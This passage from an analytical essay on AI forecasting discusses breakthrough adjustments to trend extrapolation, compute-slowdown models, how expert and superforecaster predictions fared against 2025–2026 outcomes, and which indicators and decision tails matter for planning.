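| None | 3x | 27x | 270x |
| One | 2.54x | 16x | 165x |
| Three | 1.83x | 6.1x | 61x |

A forecaster who expects one breakthrough per 14 years, as in the past, should therefore forecast an 81% chance of 16x and a 17% chance of 165x, which lowers the median from 27x to 16x. Keeping 27x as the starting point is right only if the added breakthroughs would be larger or more frequent than those in the record. Someone who thinks AI-assisted research will raise the rate to three per 14 years should remove one breakthrough from the trend and add three, which gives a 53% chance of 16x and a 34% chance of 165x.

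The correction depends on when the trend begins, because an estimate that starts in 2012 includes the Transformer and one that starts in 2019 doesn't. Scale-dependent innovations make the correction harder because their gains keep growing for years after the discovery. Removing only the Transformer's initial jump would leave its later gains in the "ordinary" rate.

### When the forecast depends on a breakthrough

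The discussion so far has assumed that progress would continue without a breakthrough, and that a breakthrough would add to it. LeCun and others think human-level AI is impossible without one. If they are right, the same breakthrough rates imply a delay. If breakthroughs arrive at random once every 14 years on average, the median wait is 9.7 years, and at three per 14 years it is 3.2 years. A forecaster who believes breakthroughs are rare should therefore expect human-level AI to arrive late if it requires one, and expect steady progress if it doesn't.

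Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, part of the research behind AI 2027, divided this problem into cases. They imagined an AI that could do all the coding at an AI company better than its best engineer, and asked how long humans alone would need to make it as good as the best researcher too. They gave a 15% chance that the first such AI would already be good enough. They gave a 55% chance that it would need new training tasks, which would take people roughly 2 to 5 years to develop, and a 30% chance that it would need a scientific advance, which they guessed would take about 5 years, with a range of 2 to 15.

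Kokotajlo and Lifland then assumed that the AI coder would make algorithmic progress five times as fast, rising to 25 times as the AI improved. This cut the overall median to about four months. Most of the disagreement with LeCun is therefore about how much AI can help find the missing idea. They acknowledge that their figures rely heavily on intuition. The speed-ups are the least tested of these figures because nobody has built such a coder yet.

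### If growth in computation slows

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, offer a way to estimate the effect of slower growth in computation. Developers use computation both to train larger models and to run experiments, and Whitfill and colleagues assume that computation, not researchers' labour, limits progress in algorithms. If both uses of computation grow at the same rate, then:

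future horizon growth = future computation growth × (past horizon growth ÷ past computation growth)

If growth in computation halves, growth in time horizons halves too. By the same reasoning, efficiency growth would eventually fall from 3x a year to 1.73x, the slow case in the worked forecast.

The delay is longest for distant milestones. Suppose time horizons double every six months, and growth in computation halves after two years.

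| Doublings needed | Years without the slowdown | Years with it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 2 | None |
| 6 | 3 | 4 | 1 year |
| 10 | 5 | 8 | 3 years |

Whitfill and colleagues applied the formula to OpenAI's projections of its spending, which imply that computation will grow more slowly from about 2028. In that case, AI would complete one-month tasks half of the time in 2033, instead of in 2029 as on the simple trend. It would reach 80% reliability on those tasks seven years later than on the simple trend.

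Those dates already look too late. The paper used the older doubling time of seven months, and later models have improved faster than that. If the reports of a one-week horizon in November 2026 are right, a working month of 167 hours is only about two doublings away. AI would reach it in mid-2027 at the recent pace of 3.6 months per doubling, and in early 2028 even if doublings took twice as long from now on.

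To check the formula, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. Horizons grew at a fairly constant rate as training computation increased about 10,000-fold, though growth levelled off somewhat at the top of that range. These results from two families give the formula modest support. METR, however, concluded that faster growth in training computation did not cause Anthropic's recent acceleration. If METR is right, the growth of horizons can change without a matching change in training computation, though computation for experiments may have grown faster.

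The formula's main limitation is its assumption about labour, which rules out a software intelligence explosion in advance. We therefore can't use the formula to judge whether AI researchers could compensate for a shortage of chips. It is best used for the slow side of a forecast, to estimate what happens if they can't.

### How past forecasts turned out

Expert panels have mostly underestimated AI, and their errors seem to come more from expecting growth that was too slow than from missing single jumps. The clearest case is a survey from April and May 2026, in which the Forecasting Research Institute asked its regular panel how long the best 80% time horizon would be at the end of the year. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a median forecast of 3.4 hours for experts and 3.5 for superforecasters. The best horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey began, so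 the experts' forecast implied a doubling about every seven months, which was the old long-run trend. A doubling every four months would have given 6.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview.

Forecasters made the same kind of error about revenue. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* examines the answers of 421 people, half of whom expected machines to outdo people at every task by 2030. Their median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. An out-of-date starting figure caused part of the error, but many of those who explained their answers also expected revenue to grow two- to threefold, when it grew almost fivefold.

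Other errors look more like missed jumps. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6%. AI did win one by then. Reasoning models had arrived in the meantime and changed both the level and the pace of progress in mathematics. But both groups also underestimated scores on three ordinary benchmarks. Across all four AI questions, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. Both groups expected clean hydrogen to become much cheaper than it did, so they weren't pessimistic about technology in general.

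In a late 2025 survey, the median expert expected the best score on a set of hard programming problems to reach 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that this was only 5 problems out of 15. The four best earlier models had each solved one problem, and three different problems between them. A real improvement of a few problems was therefore equal to the progress experts had expected over five years.

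Forecasters who expect rapid progress have also overestimated it. The 421 respondents expected a top score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified, but the best model scored 81%. Their forecast was too low on a cybersecurity test and very close on FrontierMath, at 40% against an actual 40.7%. The FrontierMath forecast may have benefited from good timing, because OpenAI's o3 had just raised the best score from 2% to 24%. Many respondents had already seen that jump and only had to predict what came next.

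AI 2027 predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, and the best score was 74.5%. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario, estimates in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) that the scenario's measurable predictions were coming true at about 65% of the expected pace. That figure depends on how the group combines the predictions. Averaging them individually gives 75%, but nearly half of them concern computation. Revenue was slightly ahead of schedule. AI's speed-up of research was behind, mainly because the group now thinks its starting estimate was too high. For time horizons, the pace was either 1.04 or 0.66 times the prediction, because the group originally published a graph with a mistake.

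A detailed scenario is also hard to grade. Eli Lifland, one of the writers of AI 2027, says in the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that its timeline was close to lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median when they began, but that adding detail makes any particular story less likely. The scenario needed both a fast trend and strong feedback from AI research. Progress at 65% of the scenario's pace would miss its dates substantially, but it is still faster than most experts expected.

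Cotra publicly revised her forecast a month after making it. In January, she predicted the longest 50% horizon at the end of 2026 by extending the trend to just under 20 hours, then adding a little in case the pace had risen, which gave a median of 24 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February. In Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026), she raised her estimate to over 100 hours. She noted that Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of METR's 19 longest software tasks at least once. She argued that people can divide very long projects into shorter pieces, so an AI that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might manage projects of almost any length.

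The one-week horizon reported in November lies between her two forecasts. Her January median was too low, and her revision looks too high, though METR has few tasks long enough to check. A doubling every four months from 12 hours in February would have given about 68 hours by December. In January she underestimated steady growth, and in her revision she may have given too much weight to one very uncertain measurement.

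### Evidence that should change a forecast

Forecasters can guard against both errors by deciding in advance what would change their minds. Todd did this in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* in spring 2026, when Anthropic's index suggested that Mythos represented six months of progress in two. He calculated that, if so, Mythos's 80% horizon should be about 6 hours. METR's figure was about half that. The result counted against a sudden acceleration, but it didn't rule out the gradual one that METR found at Anthropic in November.

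There are no standard thresholds. Those below are judgments, chosen so that ordinary noise in one measurement would rarely cross them.

| Measure | Towards a jump | Towards steady growth | Towards a slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best ECI score | At least 14 points (a year's progress) above trend at once | 10 to 18 points a year | Under 7 points in a year |
| Computation needed for a fixed result, at a fixed scale | One method cuts it tenfold, and another group confirms it | Many methods together cut it two- to fivefold a year | It falls by less than a third in a year |
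| 80% time horizon, on unchanged tasks | Quadruples within four months | Doubles every three to six months | Takes over a year to double |
| Methods that could replace language models | One gains three times as much from each tenfold increase in computation | Useful parts appear first in existing products | Gains shrink as developers scale them up |

The best sign of a faster feedback loop from AI research would be at least two leading companies doubling their pace again within a year, without faster growth in computation. AI Futures expected that, in a world that matched its scenario, AI would speed up software research 1.9-fold by the end of 2026 and reach an 80% horizon of about three working weeks. METR's estimate for Anthropic is close to 1.9-fold, though it measures overall progress. Mythos's 80% horizon was 3 hours in May. From there, doubling every four months would give only about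 12 hours by December, a tenth of the horizon AI Futures expected.

Todd also watches the price of renting chips. It normally falls by about 30% a year as chips improve, but it rose by 30% in four months in early 2026. If AI could do the work of skilled employees, companies should be willing to pay much more for the chips that run it. If the price kept rising for a year while supply grew quickly, that would suggest software was making each chip more valuable. A short rise could just be a temporary shortage caused by a popular product.

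How much a forecaster should update on a high score depends on how often noise would produce the same score. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that a company has made a breakthrough, and its next model scores a year above trend. If a breakthrough would produce such a score half of the time and noise would produce it 5% of the time, the chance of a breakthrough rises to 71%. If noise would produce it 20% of the time, the chance rises only to 38%. A second test that shares few tasks with the first is therefore more useful than a higher score on the first.

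### Decisions that depend on the median or the tail

The median forecast is enough for plans that are easy to change. A company choosing next year's AI tools, or a university updating a programming course, can follow the trend and adjust if it is wrong.

Tails matter when a mistake would be expensive or hard to reverse. Suppose a safeguard costs $10 million and would prevent a $100 million loss if efficiency rose 270x in three years. At the 19% chance in the worked forecast, the safeguard's expected benefit is $19 million. At 6%, it is $6 million. The median is 27x in both cases, so it can't help decide whether to buy the safeguard. Similar decisions include protecting models from theft, planning for emergencies and setting the point at which a regulator steps in. For a company that borrows heavily to build data centres, the lower tail matters more, because the repayments continue even if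 progress slows.

When to start preparing for a breakthrough also depends on how long the preparation takes. In speech recognition, Go and image recognition, observers had one to two years' warning, at best, that neural networks were about to take the lead. That is enough time to build a safeguard that takes six months, but work on one that takes three years has to begin while the breakthrough is still unlikely.
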